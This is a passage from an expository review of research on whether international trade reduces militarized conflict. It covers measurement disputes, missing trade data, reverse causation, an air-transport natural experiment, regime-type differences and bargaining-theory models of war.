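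Barbieri also rejected Gartzke and Li's explanation. Barbieri and Peters (2003) argued in *Measure for Mis-measure* that Gartzke and Li had used measures incompatible with Barbieri's and drawn mistaken conclusions from their mathematics. When Barbieri and Peters controlled for openness, as Gartzke and Li proposed, interdependence was still associated with more conflict. They did agree that openness promotes peace.

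This is a serious problem for the algebraic explanation. If a country's openness stays the same, its trade share and its dependence on a partner rise in exact proportion. A measure built on trade share should then behave much like one built on dependence, yet Barbieri and Peters found more conflict where Oneal found less. The studies must differ in some other way. They could differ in how they combine the two countries' scores, since salience rises when either country's share rises, while the weak-link measure ignores the more dependent country. The control variables or the data could also explain the difference.

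### Period, sample and specification

The choice of period is unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement, because both sides get their usual result from roughly the same century. Barbieri's original data end before the Second World War, but Goenner reports that her later work found similar results for 1870–1992 while also controlling for time since the last dispute. Oneal and Russett, using their own measure, found that trade reduced disputes well before the Cold War.

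When Russett and Oneal repeated their critics' specifications for 1950–92, trade reduced disputes only among politically relevant pairs. They then changed those specifications in stages, introducing a different control for time, then their preferred measures of trade and distance, and then new estimates for trade that countries had not reported. These changes strengthened the evidence for the liberal view. They also found no sign that asymmetric trade increased conflict.

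One of Russett and Oneal's tests isolates the choice of denominator. According to Goenner, they calculated salience, symmetry and interdependence from trade-to-GDP ratios and put them into Barbieri's equation with her other controls. The signs and significance of the trade coefficients changed. This is good evidence that the denominator matters, even if the algebra does not fully explain why. Their other changes are harder to interpret because they made them one after another, and the effect of each may depend on the earlier ones.

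The finding may also depend on the control for power. Barbieri controlled for *relative* capabilities, but two great powers can have the same ratio of capabilities as two very weak states. Great powers account for a large share of many countries' trade, and they have the means to get into disputes around the world. An analyst who ignores their absolute power may attribute those disputes to trade. *Power* (2007) returned to Barbieri's 1996 models and added a separate measure of each country's power. The results reversed, and interdependence appeared to restrain conflict.

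### When trade figures are missing

Statistical software normally drops a dyad-year if any variable is missing. In *Tradeoffs in Trade Data*, Boehmer, Jungblut and Stoll (2011) call this a severe problem for research on trade and peace. A researcher can accept the smaller sample, assume that unreported trade was zero, or impute it (estimate it from other information).

These choices can reverse the result, as an invented example shows:

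| | Dyad-years | Disputes | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy trade | 400 | 12 | 3% |
| Light trade | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| No trade figures | 800 | 40 | 5% |

If the researcher drops the pairs without trade figures, heavy traders appear more dangerous, with a dispute risk of 3 percent against 2 percent for light traders. If the researcher assumes that these pairs did not trade, the light-trade group has 48 disputes in 1,200 dyad-years, or 4 percent, and trade appears to bring peace. But if the pairs without figures were mostly remote countries with only 4 disputes among them, the same assumption would lower the risk for light traders to 1 percent, and trade would look even more dangerous than if the researcher had dropped those pairs.

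The right choice therefore depends on why the figures are missing. Enemies may report no trade because they have stopped trading, in which case zero is correct. Poor countries may not keep good records. Peterson and Thies, in *Supplemental Appendix for "Beyond Ricardo"*, found the gaps mostly in trade between developing countries. In their study of intra-industry trade, in which countries exchange similar kinds of goods, filling the gaps increased the sample from 191,175 to 236,178 dyad-years. The coefficient on intra-industry trade was −6.7 with zeros and −3.1 with imputed values, and both estimates were statistically significant. Peterson and Thies suspected that zeros might be more accurate, because imputation assumes that figures are missing at random and theirs almost certainly were not.

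Barbieri thought her opponents were too willing to fill such gaps. In *Trading Data* (2009), Barbieri, Keshk and Pollins tested the assumptions behind the existing datasets, found them often unwarranted, and introduced a new trade dataset for the Correlates of War Project. One of their main targets was the expanded trade data of Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, who replied in *On Ignoring Missing Data and the Robustness of Trade and Conflict Results* (2010). As his title suggests, choosing to leave the gaps empty can also affect the results.

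### What remains of Barbieri's finding

Barbieri developed her case in a book, *The Liberal Illusion* (2002), which also covers escalation, individual states and the international system. Her publisher says that trade-based strategies for peace "appear to offer little hope of achieving their goals." The favorable reviews the publisher chose to quote praise the book's importance more than they endorse that conclusion. Nils Petter Gleditsch wrote in the *Journal of Peace Research* that "her work cannot be ignored." Kathy Powers valued the book for specifying when trade reduces conflict and when it increases it, which is a more qualified claim than the title suggests. A year after the book came out, Oneal counted more than 30 published or forthcoming studies in which interdependence made conflict less likely.

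Such a count does not settle the dispute, because many of the studies use similar data and measures. Goenner compared the two sides' models more directly. One test added each model's predictions to the other model to see whether they improved it. Oneal and Russett's predictions improved Barbieri's model (t = 11.15), and hers also improved theirs (t = 3.26). Each model therefore contains useful information that the other lacks, though some of it may come from control variables such as distance rather than from trade.

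Goenner then used Bayesian model averaging, which estimates how probable each combination of variables is, given the data, and averages the results, giving more weight to the more probable combinations. Goenner kept only combinations at least one-twentieth as probable as the most probable one. Neither side's trade measures helped to predict conflict, but joint democracy still reduced it.

This is evidence against strong claims from either side, but the method could easily miss a modest but real effect of trade, because it penalizes each extra variable by an amount that grows with the sample. With 100,000 dyad-years, a variable needs a t-statistic of about 3.4 before a model that includes it becomes more probable than one that does not. An ordinary significance test requires about 2.

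Other researchers have had mixed results with trade share. When Peterson and Thies applied Barbieri's salience measure to data from 1962–2000, the coefficient was −2.28 with a standard error of 4.32, so they could not tell whether salience raised or lowered the risk of conflict. Hauser's doctoral dissertation, *A Little Bit Louder Now* (2006), did find that the more a state traded with a partner, the more likely it was to start a conflict with that partner and the more force it used. He considered both of the main trade datasets flawed, Barbieri's because of missing values and Gleditsch's because of biased GDP figures. In his 1950–2000 data, a given state started a conflict with a given partner only about once in 3,600 years, so even a large percentage increase in risk would mean few additional conflicts.

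Overall, the evidence does not support the general claim that trading more with a country makes a dispute with it more likely. Barbieri's result is more plausible as a finding about countries that concentrate their trade on a few partners, and even there it depends on how the statistical model is specified. Concentration may also be a consequence of hostility. A government that has quarreled with most of its trading partners, or that faces sanctions, will do a larger share of its trade with the partners that remain, even if they have given it no new reason to fight.

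## Does trade cause peace, or does peace cause trade?

Countries that trade heavily may have fewer disputes simply because peace is good for trade. A merchant who expects fighting will ship goods elsewhere or demand a higher profit to cover the risk. Trade will then be low wherever conflict is likely, even if trade does nothing to prevent it. Researchers call this reverse causation. Early studies tried to rule it out using the timing of trade and disputes and more elaborate equations, but their results conflicted. The best evidence that trade itself reduces conflict comes from a 2026 study of air transport, although its estimate may also include some effects of travel.

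### How conflict reduces trade

Governments, like merchants, cut trade with countries they distrust. Oneal and Russett explain that a state may fear its rival will gain more from their trade and spend the extra gains on its military. During the Cold War, governments restricted much of the trade between East and West, although the two sides were not at war. States also encourage trade with countries they consider reliable suppliers of food, raw materials and military technology. In both cases, trade responds to a change in political relations.

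Recent studies confirm that trade responds to the danger of war as well as to war itself. *Rivalries, War, and Trade* (Garfinkel, Linask and Zylkin, 2025) examined strategic rivalries, in which states see each other as military threats, between 1950 and 2019, and found that a rivalry can significantly reduce trade, apart from any damage that fighting does. *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade* (Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui, 2026) found that military conflict and hostility over trade both greatly reduce trade. Most of the hostility it measured occurred in routine diplomacy and had no effect on trade. The paper estimates that worsening relations over the past decade have put about $334 billion of trade at risk, half of it between the United States and China.

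Friendship between governments can also lead to both trade and peace, so a simple correlation could overstate how much trade reduces conflict. It could also understate the effect, because countries that are close together can both trade more and fight more.

Reverse causation is compatible with the commercial peace. If governments avoid war because they would lose trade, war must reduce trade, so liberals expect trade and war to affect each other. Russett and Oneal estimated that a dispute between two countries reduces their trade by only 8 percent. Oneal and Russett took this figure as some evidence that reverse causation does not explain their results, but they called it "hardly decisive."

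The same figure is a problem for the liberal argument. If two countries' trade is worth 1.25 percent of the larger one's GDP, which is high for neighbors, losing 8 percent of that trade would cost the larger country only 0.1 percent of its GDP. Trade would restrain its government only if the government feared a much greater loss, perhaps because the dispute might turn into a war.

### Does past trade predict future peace?

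Oneal and Russett tried to separate cause from effect by adapting a test that the economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969. Granger suggested that X might be a cause of Y if past values of X improve a prediction of Y that already uses past values of Y. For trade and conflict, this means asking whether a pair's past trade helps to predict a new dispute when the analyst already knows about the pair's past disputes. This is the form of their seven-year model of fatal disputes:

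ln(pₜ / (1 − pₜ)) = a + b₁ × tradeₜ₋₁ + … + b₇ × tradeₜ₋₇ + c₁ × disputeₜ₋₁ + … + c₇ × disputeₜ₋₇ + …

pₜ is the probability that a fatal dispute begins in year t. The b terms cover the pair's past trade, and the c terms cover its past fatal disputes. The sum of the seven b coefficients is the effect of trade staying higher for the whole period. Oneal and Russett added earlier years until another year of past disputes no longer mattered, which took seven years for fatal disputes and six for disputes of all kinds.

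They applied the test to nearly 10,000 pairs of countries between 1885 and 1992 and found that past trade helped predict peace. Their estimate of a 32 percent reduction in fatal disputes comes from this test. The evidence for democracy and shared international organizations was stronger, because chance alone would produce those results less than once in a thousand times.

The test improves on using only last year's trade figure, because a pair's past disputes partly stand in for unmeasured causes of hostility. If two countries have quarreled over a river for decades, their record of disputes will probably reflect it. But the test can still mislead when traders anticipate a conflict. Suppose two governments fall out over a province in 2001. Traders expect trouble and halve their business in 2002, and troops clash in 2004. The pair had no earlier disputes, so its trade predicts the clash better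 than its conflict record does. The test would count this as evidence that trade prevents conflict, although trade fell only because traders expected the conflict.

Garfinkel and colleagues' results suggest that this happens in practice, since rivalry reduces trade even without a war. Oneal and Russett say their test shows only which change comes first, and they rely on theory to argue that one causes the other. Similar tests on smaller samples gave less consistent results. Oneal and Russett report that one study of the United States and the Warsaw Pact found that trade reduced conflict, while studies of 16 and 19 pairs of countries found mixed effects.

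### Estimating both effects together

Another approach is to write one equation for trade and another for conflict, and estimate them together:

trade = a₁ + b₁ × conflict + c₁ × size of the economies + d₁ × distance + …

conflict = a₂ + b₂ × trade + …

The coefficient b₁ gives the effect of conflict on trade, and b₂ gives the effect of trade on conflict. Kim (1998), an early study covering 1950 to 1985, concluded that trade affected conflict more strongly than conflict affected trade. But Keshk, Pollins and Reuveny (2004) and Kim and Rousseau (2005) found that conflict reduced trade and that trade did not reduce conflict. If they were right, earlier studies had mostly measured how much peace helps trade.

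To estimate b₂, researchers need an instrument as well as a second equation. An instrument is something that changes trade but has no other effect on conflict. When researchers leave a factor out of the conflict equation but keep it in the trade equation, they assume that it affects conflict only through trade, so the choice of what to leave out can determine the answer.

Distance shows how this can go wrong. Suppose being close doubles two countries' trade, and doubling trade lowers their annual risk of a dispute by 0.4 percentage points. Being close also puts their armies within reach of each other, which raises the risk by 1 point. The risk is then 0.6 points higher for close pairs than for distant pairs. If distance appears only in the trade equation, the model will attribute the whole 0.6-point increase to trade, even though trade reduced the risk. A smaller error of the same kind could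 make a real benefit look like no effect.

Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010), in *Trade Does Promote Peace*, argued that mistakes of this sort explained both negative results. The gravity model, the standard economic model of trade, predicts more trade between large economies and less between distant ones. Size and distance also affect conflict, because large states can send forces farther and distance makes fighting harder. One study had left distance out of its equation for disputes, and the other had not controlled adequately for size or power. When Hegre and colleagues corrected these problems and reanalyzed the data, they again found that trade reduced conflict. The result held even with extensive controls for traders' expectations of violence.

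They also argued on logical grounds that if conflict damages trade, leaders who ignore that loss are behaving irrationally, so trade should make conflict less likely, other things being equal. This is a good reason to expect some effect, but not necessarily one large enough to detect. A leader can rationally accept a small loss of trade for territory that seems much more valuable.

Keshk, Reuveny and Pollins had returned to the question in an article earlier in 2010. *For better trade, give peace a chance* (2010), their publisher's account of the article, explains that they objected to measuring proximity by the distance between capital cities. Armies usually fight near borders, and governments have moved their capitals without making war with a neighbor any more or less likely, so most models of conflict use contiguity instead. They also varied the treatment of missing trade figures and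 the definition of conflict, and got results that supported several different theories. They called the evidence that trade brings peace "weak and inconsistent" however they modeled proximity, and the evidence that conflict reduces trade "strong and consistent."

Keshk, Reuveny and Pollins reasonably criticize measuring distance between capital cities, since two neighbors may have capitals far apart. But that does not justify assuming that distance has no direct effect on conflict. For countries on different continents, even a crude measure captures how far an army would have to travel. Their stronger point is that the estimated effect of trade on conflict changes with so many reasonable modeling choices. Both sides agree that conflict reduces trade. They continued to disagree about whether trade reduces conflict because neither had a convincing source of variation in trade. Keshk, Reuveny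 and Pollins still thought that trade might help countries settle their differences peacefully in limited circumstances, particularly when the countries were already at peace.

### When one dispute leads to another

Two-equation models still treat most pairs of countries as separate cases, but one dispute can lead to another, as in 1939. Relations with third countries also matter, since two states with a common enemy have a reason not to fight each other.

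In *Disputes, democracies, and dependencies*, Ward, Siverson and Cao (2007) used a model that allowed for geographical proximity, disputes that share an initiator or a target, and more complicated ties among several states. Trade, democracy and shared organizations then lost most of their statistical power, although pairs of democracies were still less likely to have disputes.

Ward and colleagues also tested how well the models predicted data not used to estimate them. This guards against overfitting, in which a model fits accidental features of its original data and so predicts new data poorly. They concluded that overfitting affected many frequently cited results, and that none of the three liberal variables had much predictive power.

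When disputes are rare, trade can reduce them and still be a weak predictor of them. Suppose that half of all pairs trade heavily, and that heavy trade lowers a pair's risk of a dispute from 1 percent a year to 0.7 percent. That is a 30 percent reduction, but the best prediction for every pair is still that it will stay at peace. A forecaster who knew how much each pair traded could say only that about 59 percent of disputes will occur among the light traders, compared with 50 percent if trade did not matter.

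The loss of statistical power weakens the liberal case more, because it suggests that much of trade's apparent effect came from disputes clustering around particular countries and regions. Still, controlling for how often a state gets into disputes might remove some of trade's real effect, as controlling for years of peace can.

### A natural experiment in air transport

Researchers can rely less on controls if they find an event that changed trade for reasons unrelated to politics. *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, uses the development of air transport as that event. Economists had already used it to study whether trade makes countries richer.

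Long-range jets, dedicated freight aircraft and better-organized airline networks made it cheaper to move goods by air from the 1960s onward, with faster progress in the 1980s. Countries gained most if ships between them had to take a long detour that aircraft could avoid. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, by the economist Philip Luck and study co-author Christopher Meissner, gives the example of Lithuania and Iraq. A ship from Lithuania must sail about 14,000 kilometers through the Suez Canal to reach Iraq, while the direct air route is less than 3,000 kilometers, nearly 80 percent shorter. Air transport made little difference to trade between Germany and Norway, which already had a short sea route.

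Comparing distances alone would not be enough, because Lithuania and Iraq differ from Germany and Norway in many other ways. What matters is that the technology improved over time. If trade caused peace, conflict should have fallen more between countries with roundabout sea routes than between countries with direct ones as air transport became cheaper. The calculation is, in simplified form:

effect of trade on conflict = change in conflict linked to air transport / change in trade linked to air transport

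Suppose, with invented numbers, that air transport raised trade by 40 percent for pairs of countries with roundabout sea routes, compared with other pairs, and reduced their risk of conflict by 16 percent. Dividing the logarithmic change in risk (−0.174) by the logarithmic change in trade (0.336) gives −0.52. Doubling trade would then multiply the risk by 2 to the power of −0.52, or 0.70, a reduction of 30 percent.

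In data for 1962 to 2014, Feng and colleagues found that doubling the trade between two countries lowered the probability of militarized conflict by roughly 30 percent, and that the conflicts that did occur were less intense. For a pair with an annual risk of 0.5 percent, the risk would fall to 0.35 percent. Among 1,000 such pairs, that would mean three or four conflicts a year instead of five.

This estimate may not hold for very large increases in trade. If every doubling of trade cuts the remaining risk of war by 30 percent, a fourfold increase would cut the risk by 51 percent. If each doubling instead removes the same number of percentage points, a fourfold increase would cut it by 60 percent, and a sixteenfold increase would produce a probability below zero. The estimate also describes trade that aircraft made possible, much of it probably in light and valuable goods, so it may not apply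 to a country that buys more oil or grain.

The effect is surprisingly large. Correcting for reverse causation should normally shrink the estimated benefit of trade, because it removes the part of the correlation that comes from peace encouraging trade. Oneal and Russett found a 32 percent reduction in fatal disputes when trade rose from the 10th to the 90th percentile among neighboring pairs, probably several doublings. Yet Feng and colleagues found a similar reduction for a single doubling.

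There are several possible reasons. Errors in the trade figures tend to weaken an ordinary correlation, and a good instrument can correct for them. Proximity may also have hidden part of trade's benefit in earlier studies, because it increases both trade and conflict. But an estimate can also be too large if the instrument reduces conflict in some way other than through trade.

Feng and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different event. In 1985, the Soviet Union began opening its airspace to foreign airlines, which shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia and sharply increased trade. CSIS reports that the result was the same and describes the two strategies as independent. The timing of the Soviet opening is more convincing than gradual improvements in aircraft, because British and Japanese traders did not control Soviet policy.

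However, in *The Importance of Business Travel for Trade*, Söderlund (2020) attributes the Soviet decision partly to a general turn toward the West at the end of the Cold War. (The Soviet Union also wanted the foreign currency it could earn by charging airlines for air traffic control.) That turn toward the West could have reduced conflict in Europe and East Asia without any increase in trade. Both tests also depend on air links, so if flying people abroad promotes peace directly, both estimates will be too large.

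Two countries may avoid disputes while remaining hostile. Using records of which governments saw each other as competitors and threatening enemies, Feng and colleagues found that more trade significantly reduced the probability of a strategic rivalry. If they are right, trade affects how governments see each other before they threaten force. Garfinkel and colleagues found that rivalry also suppresses trade, so a correlation alone could not show that trade reduces rivalry. That conclusion depends on the same instrument as the main result.

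### Could air links prevent conflict in other ways?

An instrument is valid only if it affects conflict through trade alone. Feng and colleagues report that their result holds up against many other explanations, but no statistical test can fully establish that an instrument meets this condition. Air transport changed far more than the cost of shipping goods, so it could have affected conflict in other ways.

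Travel is the most serious concern. Söderlund found that the cost of business travel explains much of why trade falls with distance, and suggested that meeting in person is important for trade. Feicheng Wang and co-authors found that air connections increased trade only in industries that depend heavily on specialized business relationships or on contracts that cannot cover every contingency. They concluded that personal contact helps people exchange complex knowledge that is hard to write down.

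The instrument can still be valid if travel reduces conflict only by increasing trade, as when managers fly abroad to sign contracts. But if the visits themselves make people less hostile or help officials resolve quarrels, the method wrongly attributes those effects to trade. In the invented example, air transport reduced the risk of conflict by 16 percent. If trade accounted for only half of that reduction, doubling trade would reduce the risk by about 16 percent instead of 30.

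There is also evidence that aircraft increase trade by making goods cheaper to carry. *Fly the Unfriendly Skies* (2024) used changes in flight distances over time to show that longer flights reduced airborne trade. Almost all of the reduction came from products that countries traded only intermittently and stopped shipping when the distance increased. This supports the cargo explanation but does not rule out a separate effect of travel on peace. The distinction matters for policy because a tariff raises the price of imports without preventing business people, students or tourists from flying.

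Migration could have a similar effect. Cheaper flights make it easier to move abroad and keep in touch with family, and migrants may trade with their country of origin and oppose war with it. But they may also bring political quarrels with them, so the direction of this bias is harder to predict.

The military use of aircraft probably biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Aircraft carry troops and weapons as well as cargo, and they would be most useful against countries that ships can reach only by a long detour. If air power made conflict between such countries more likely, the true benefit of trade would be larger than the estimate.

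Political relations also determine where airlines can fly. According to the Cato Institute, agreements between pairs of governments have regulated much of international air transport since the mid-1940s. If a study used actual flights as its instrument, it would be hard to separate the effect of the flights from the effect of the friendly relations that allowed them. Feng and colleagues avoid much of this problem by relying on geography and technology, which do not depend on whether two governments are on good terms.

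But countries with roundabout sea routes are not randomly distributed. Many of these routes connect Europe with Asia, and relations between those regions changed for many reasons between 1962 and 2014. The Cold War and several Asian wars ended, and China opened its economy. CSIS reports that the largest effects were in East and Southeast Asia, led by China, South Korea, Thailand, Myanmar and the Philippines, and presents trade as a plausible contributor to the region's stability. That claim is reasonable, but the effects of growing trade are especially difficult to separate from those of other political changes in this region.

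Ahsan, Panza and Song found a smaller effect in *Atlantic Trade and the Decline of Conflict in Europe*, which covers the mid-seventeenth to the early nineteenth century. They used changes in Atlantic winds and tropical cyclones to isolate changes in trade. Growing Atlantic trade, they found, reduced the probability of a new conflict within Europe by 14.35 percent, from a baseline of 2.30 percent to about 1.97 percent. In their account, trade raised wages and reduced the size of armies, and the prospect of losing trade also deterred conflict.

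This instrument has its own weakness, because storms affect warships as well as merchant ships. But if bad weather prevented both trade and fighting, trade would look more dangerous than it was, so this weakness cannot easily explain a peaceful effect. The finding is useful because it does not depend on aircraft or Cold War politics, although it concerns European countries' trade across the Atlantic rather than trade between the countries that might fight.

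### Does trade restrain authoritarian governments?

An average effect may hide large differences between governments. Ito (2025), in *Trade and War, Revisited*, argues that a democratic leader who goes to war with an important trading partner risks losing the votes of the consumers and workers who suffer, while an authoritarian leader has less reason to worry about them. Ito tested this with data for 1976 to 2014, dividing countries into democracies, authoritarian states and hybrid regimes, which combine features of both.

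The model uses fixed effects for each pair and also adjusts for everything that changes in each country from year to year. It therefore asks whether a pair has fewer disputes when its trade is unusually high, given what is happening to each country's trade and conflicts overall. Ito's published coefficients imply the following changes when trade doubles:

| Type of pair | Change in disputes per 100,000 observations |
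|---|---|
| Two democracies | −34 |
| Democracy and hybrid regime | −7 |
| Democracy and authoritarian state | −8 |
| Two hybrid regimes | +3 |
| Authoritarian state and hybrid regime | +9 |
| Two authoritarian states | +9 |

The effect for a democracy and an authoritarian state is about a quarter of that for two democracies. For two authoritarian states, the estimated increase in disputes is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The pattern is similar when Ito counts only disputes in which a state used force, and when he removes oil and natural gas from the trade figures.

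Even the effect for democracies is small compared with Feng and colleagues' estimate. About 440 of every 100,000 observations in Ito's data involve a dispute, so a reduction of 34 per 100,000 is about 8 percent of the average risk. The relative reduction could be larger for democracies if their disputes are rarer to begin with. Ito's method may also understate the effect for pairs at real risk of conflict, because it includes many pairs that never had a dispute, however much their trade changed, and these pull the average effect toward zero.

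Ito's evidence is also weaker on causation. He first tried the two instruments from an influential 2008 study by Martin, Mayer and Thoenig. One was the tariff reductions that rich countries give poor ones, on the assumption that poverty determines who qualifies and that the tariffs do not affect conflict directly. The other measured each country's remoteness by how many large alternative suppliers it had nearby. Ito found values of 5 and 8 in a tariff variable that should have contained only 0, 1 or 2. After he corrected the calculation, the tariff instrument no longer predicted trade as expected. The remoteness instrument also failed.

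He therefore used trade from earlier years. For pairs of democracies, higher trade in the previous year went with fewer disputes, even after he removed cases with three or more consecutive years of conflict. This reduces the risk that a continuing dispute explains the result, but traders may still have withdrawn because they expected a new one.

Ito's results also conflict with the account of East Asia. China remained authoritarian throughout the period, and Myanmar spent most of it under military rule, yet both are on CSIS's list of countries where trade did most to reduce the risk of conflict. The list may reflect how much each country's trade grew, with the same average effect applied to every pair. If so, it does not show that trade restrained the governments of China and Myanmar in particular. Feng and colleagues have the better method for establishing that trade reduces conflict on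 average. Ito provides more direct evidence about which governments trade restrains, but lacks a reliable instrument. Applying the air transport test separately to democratic and authoritarian pairs would show more convincingly whether trade restrains both.

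## By what route could trade prevent a war?

The opportunity-cost argument holds that governments avoid war because they would lose trade. In *The Impact of War on Trade*, Anderton and Carter (2001) spell out its three premises: countries gain substantially from trade, serious conflict disrupts it, and leaders consider that loss when deciding whether to fight. If any of these is false, the argument fails. Some bargaining theorists also object that a government can demand more from an opponent that fears losing trade, so the risk of war might not change. They suggest that economic ties instead prevent war by letting governments show how determined they are without fighting.

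### Does war stop trade?

Barbieri and Levy (1999), in *Sleeping with the Enemy*, tested the premise that war disrupts trade, which both liberals and realists had generally accepted. They used interrupted time series, which looks for a change in the level or trend of trade between two countries when they go to war. In most cases they found no significant effect. Trade sometimes fell, but rarely permanently, and it often rose after the war.

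According to Anderton and Carter, that study covered only seven pairs of countries, none of them pairs of major powers. A test on a single pair can also miss a real decline, because trade varies from year to year for many reasons and most wars take up only a few years of the series. Anderton and Carter therefore ran a similar test on 27 pairs. Barbieri and Levy (2001), in *Does War Impede Trade*, thought the results were mixed. Anderton and Carter, in *On Disruption of Trade by War* (2001), replied that war had significantly disrupted trade in 21 of the 27 pairs, including 17 of the 19 that fought long wars. Trade was significantly disrupted in only four of the other eight pairs, so a government that expects a short war may have less reason to worry about its trade. Barbieri and Levy also argued that even if war reduces trade, it doesn't follow that leaders stay out of wars for that reason,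 and counting pairs can't settle whether they do.

Glick and Taylor (2010) found in *Collateral Damage* that wars have large and lasting effects on trade and national income. They estimated that for the two world wars, lost trade might have cost at least as much as the direct losses economists usually count, such as lost human capital.

The loss from interrupted trade depends heavily on how long the trade takes to recover. Suppose a country gains 1 percent of GDP a year from trading with a neighbor. If a two-year war stops this trade and it recovers as soon as the war ends, the country loses 2 percent of one year's GDP. If the trade takes another ten years to recover at a steady pace, the country loses a further 5 percent, for a total of 7 percent.

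Governments can also choose which trade to stop. *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies* (Grinberg 2021) argues that they want to keep earning revenue from trade without strengthening the enemy's army. They therefore keep trading products that the enemy would need a long time to turn into military power, and products that are essential to their own economy. Grinberg finds that governments ban more products when they expect a longer war. MIT Security Studies Program's *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce* explains that a state fighting for its survival will probably give up even essential imports from the enemy, while a state in a less dangerous war can keep buying them. Russia and Ukraine continued some of their trade after the invasion.

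Grinberg's *Trade in War* (2025) applies the argument to major powers in the Crimean War, both world wars and several wars since 1989. According to *Hope despite Hostility* (2025), an IMF review of the book, trade between enemies should have been least likely in these cases.

If Grinberg is right, the opportunity cost that matters is the one a government expects when it decides whether to fight. A government that expects a short and limited war also expects to keep the trade it needs most, so it expects to lose little. If the war turns out to be long, that trade disappears, but the loss comes too late to deter the government. Grinberg concludes that trade is unlikely to prevent war between highly interdependent states.

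That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it, because all these studies look at wars that took place. If governments usually avoid wars that would destroy all their trade and sometimes start wars that would destroy little of it, recorded wars would mostly be ones in which trade survived, even though trade had prevented many others. *Investing in the Peace* (Gartzke, Li and Boehmer 2001) summarizes a related point by the political scientist James Morrow. Traders withdraw when they expect a conflict, so too little trade may remain by the time a crisis arrives to deter either government. The evidence on wartime trade does show that war rarely destroys all of it and that the loss varies widely. A country's total trade with a rival is therefore an upper limit on the trade it would lose by fighting.

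### Why war needs a further explanation

The prospect of losing trade, even a lot of it, prevents war less directly than the opportunity-cost argument suggests. According to the bargaining theory of war, which James Fearon developed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), war is a failure to reach a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Because war is always costly, such a settlement should in principle exist whether or not the two countries trade.

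Suppose states A and B dispute a province worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60 percent chance of winning all of it, and the war costs each side 10.

- A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from a war.
- B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 from a war.

A will accept any share above 50, and B will accept any division that leaves it more than 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both sides than war. Now suppose that a war would also cost one or both of them 20 in lost trade.

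| Who loses trade in a war | A's value for war | B's value for war | Shares for A that both prefer to war | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 30 | 50 to 70 | 60 |
| Both lose 20 | 30 | 10 | 30 to 90 | 60 |
| Only B loses 20 | 50 | 10 | 50 to 90 | 70 |

The width of the range equals the two sides' combined costs of war, which are 20 without trade, 60 when both sides depend on it, and 40 when only B does. Trade widens the range, but A and B already had settlements available without it. If only B depends on the trade, A can also demand more. A settlement in the middle of the range would give A 70 instead of 60, although A's army is no stronger.

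Trade can still prevent a war when it is worth a lot compared with the thing in dispute. If B stood to lose more than 30 in trade, it would rather give up the whole province than fight, so it would accept any demand. Gartzke and colleagues agree that opportunity costs can prevent disputes in such cases, but they expect this mostly in minor quarrels. Few economic ties are worth as much to a government as the issues it would consider fighting a major war over.

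Fearon's explanation of why governments fight includes two problems that can prevent a settlement. One is private information. Each side knows its own strength and willingness to suffer better than its opponent does, and has a reason to exaggerate them. The other is a commitment problem, in which one side cannot bind itself to keep a settlement later, often because its power is growing. If trade prevents wars, it must make at least one of these problems less dangerous.

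### Does the other side simply demand more?

Gartzke and colleagues argued that the prospect of losing trade does nothing to solve the problem of private information. In their example, A and B dispute $100, and each has an even chance of winning a war over it. The war would cost A $20. It would cost B between $0 and $40, with every amount equally likely, but only B knows the actual figure. A offers B a share of the money, and B either accepts it or fights.

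In the model's solution, A offers B $30. B expects $50 from a war, minus the costs of fighting, so it fights if those costs are below $20, which happens half the time. The model then adds $10 in gains from trade for each side if they stay at peace. This makes B more reluctant to fight, but A knows this and cuts its offer to $20. Peace is still worth $30 in total to B, so B still fights half the time. If this is right, A takes the benefit of B's reluctance to fight, and trade doesn't change the risk of war.

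Polachek and Xiang (2008), in *How Opportunity Costs Decrease the Probability of War*, found a mistake in the proof. Gartzke and colleagues had A make an offer that suits the average opponent, but A should choose the offer that gives it the highest expected payoff. A lower offer leaves A with more money if B accepts, but it makes war more likely, and a war costs A $20. Without trade, A's best offer is $40, which gives it $52.50 on average, compared with $50 for the offer of $30.

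If each side also gains $10 from trade, A's best offer is still $40. B has more reason to accept a low offer, but A has more reason to avoid a war, and the two effects cancel. B gets $50 in total from accepting, so it never fights. Polachek and Xiang worked out A's best offer in the cases with no trade and with $10 for each side. The same calculation gives the risks of war and the other rows of this table:

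| Gains from trade | A's best offer | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40 | 25% |
| $5 for each side | $40 | 12.5% |
| $10 for each side | $40 | 0% |
| $10 for B only | $35 | 12.5% |
| $10 for A only | $45 | 12.5% |

In Polachek and Xiang's general version, B's cost of war is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and:

probability of war = (1 − A's cost of war − A's gains from trade − B's gains from trade) / 2

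If war's cost to A is 0.4, the probability of war is 30 percent without trade and 20 percent if trade is worth 0.1 to each side. War does not happen once A's cost, the value of trade to A and the value of trade to B add up to 1 or more.

In this model, the risk of war depends only on the sum of the two sides' gains from trade, while the division of those gains affects the terms of the settlement. By the weak-link measure in Oneal and Russett's studies, trade that benefits only B would do almost nothing for peace. In this model, it has half the effect of trade that gives each side that same benefit. The less dependent side gets a better deal, but it still can't be sure how much it can safely demand.

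The exact numbers depend on the simplifying assumptions that A makes a single offer B cannot negotiate, that every cost is equally likely, and that both sides know what the trade is worth. The last assumption matters because uncertainty about the value of the trade could itself cause a war, as Gartzke and colleagues point out. If A overestimates how much B needs the trade, A will demand too much. The formula includes only the gains that a war would destroy, so any trade that continues between enemies has no effect on the risk.

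Even so, Polachek and Xiang's correction restores the basic opportunity-cost argument. A government that can exploit its opponent's fear of losing trade usually won't exploit that fear fully, because it doesn't know exactly how much the opponent will tolerate before it fights, and because a war would hurt both sides.

### Threats that frighten investors

Gartzke and colleagues had another explanation for why countries with close economic ties fight less. A government that is bluffing makes the same threats as one that is ready to fight, so an opponent learns very little from words alone. The opponent learns more from an action that harms the government taking it, because a government that is only bluffing is less willing to accept that harm.

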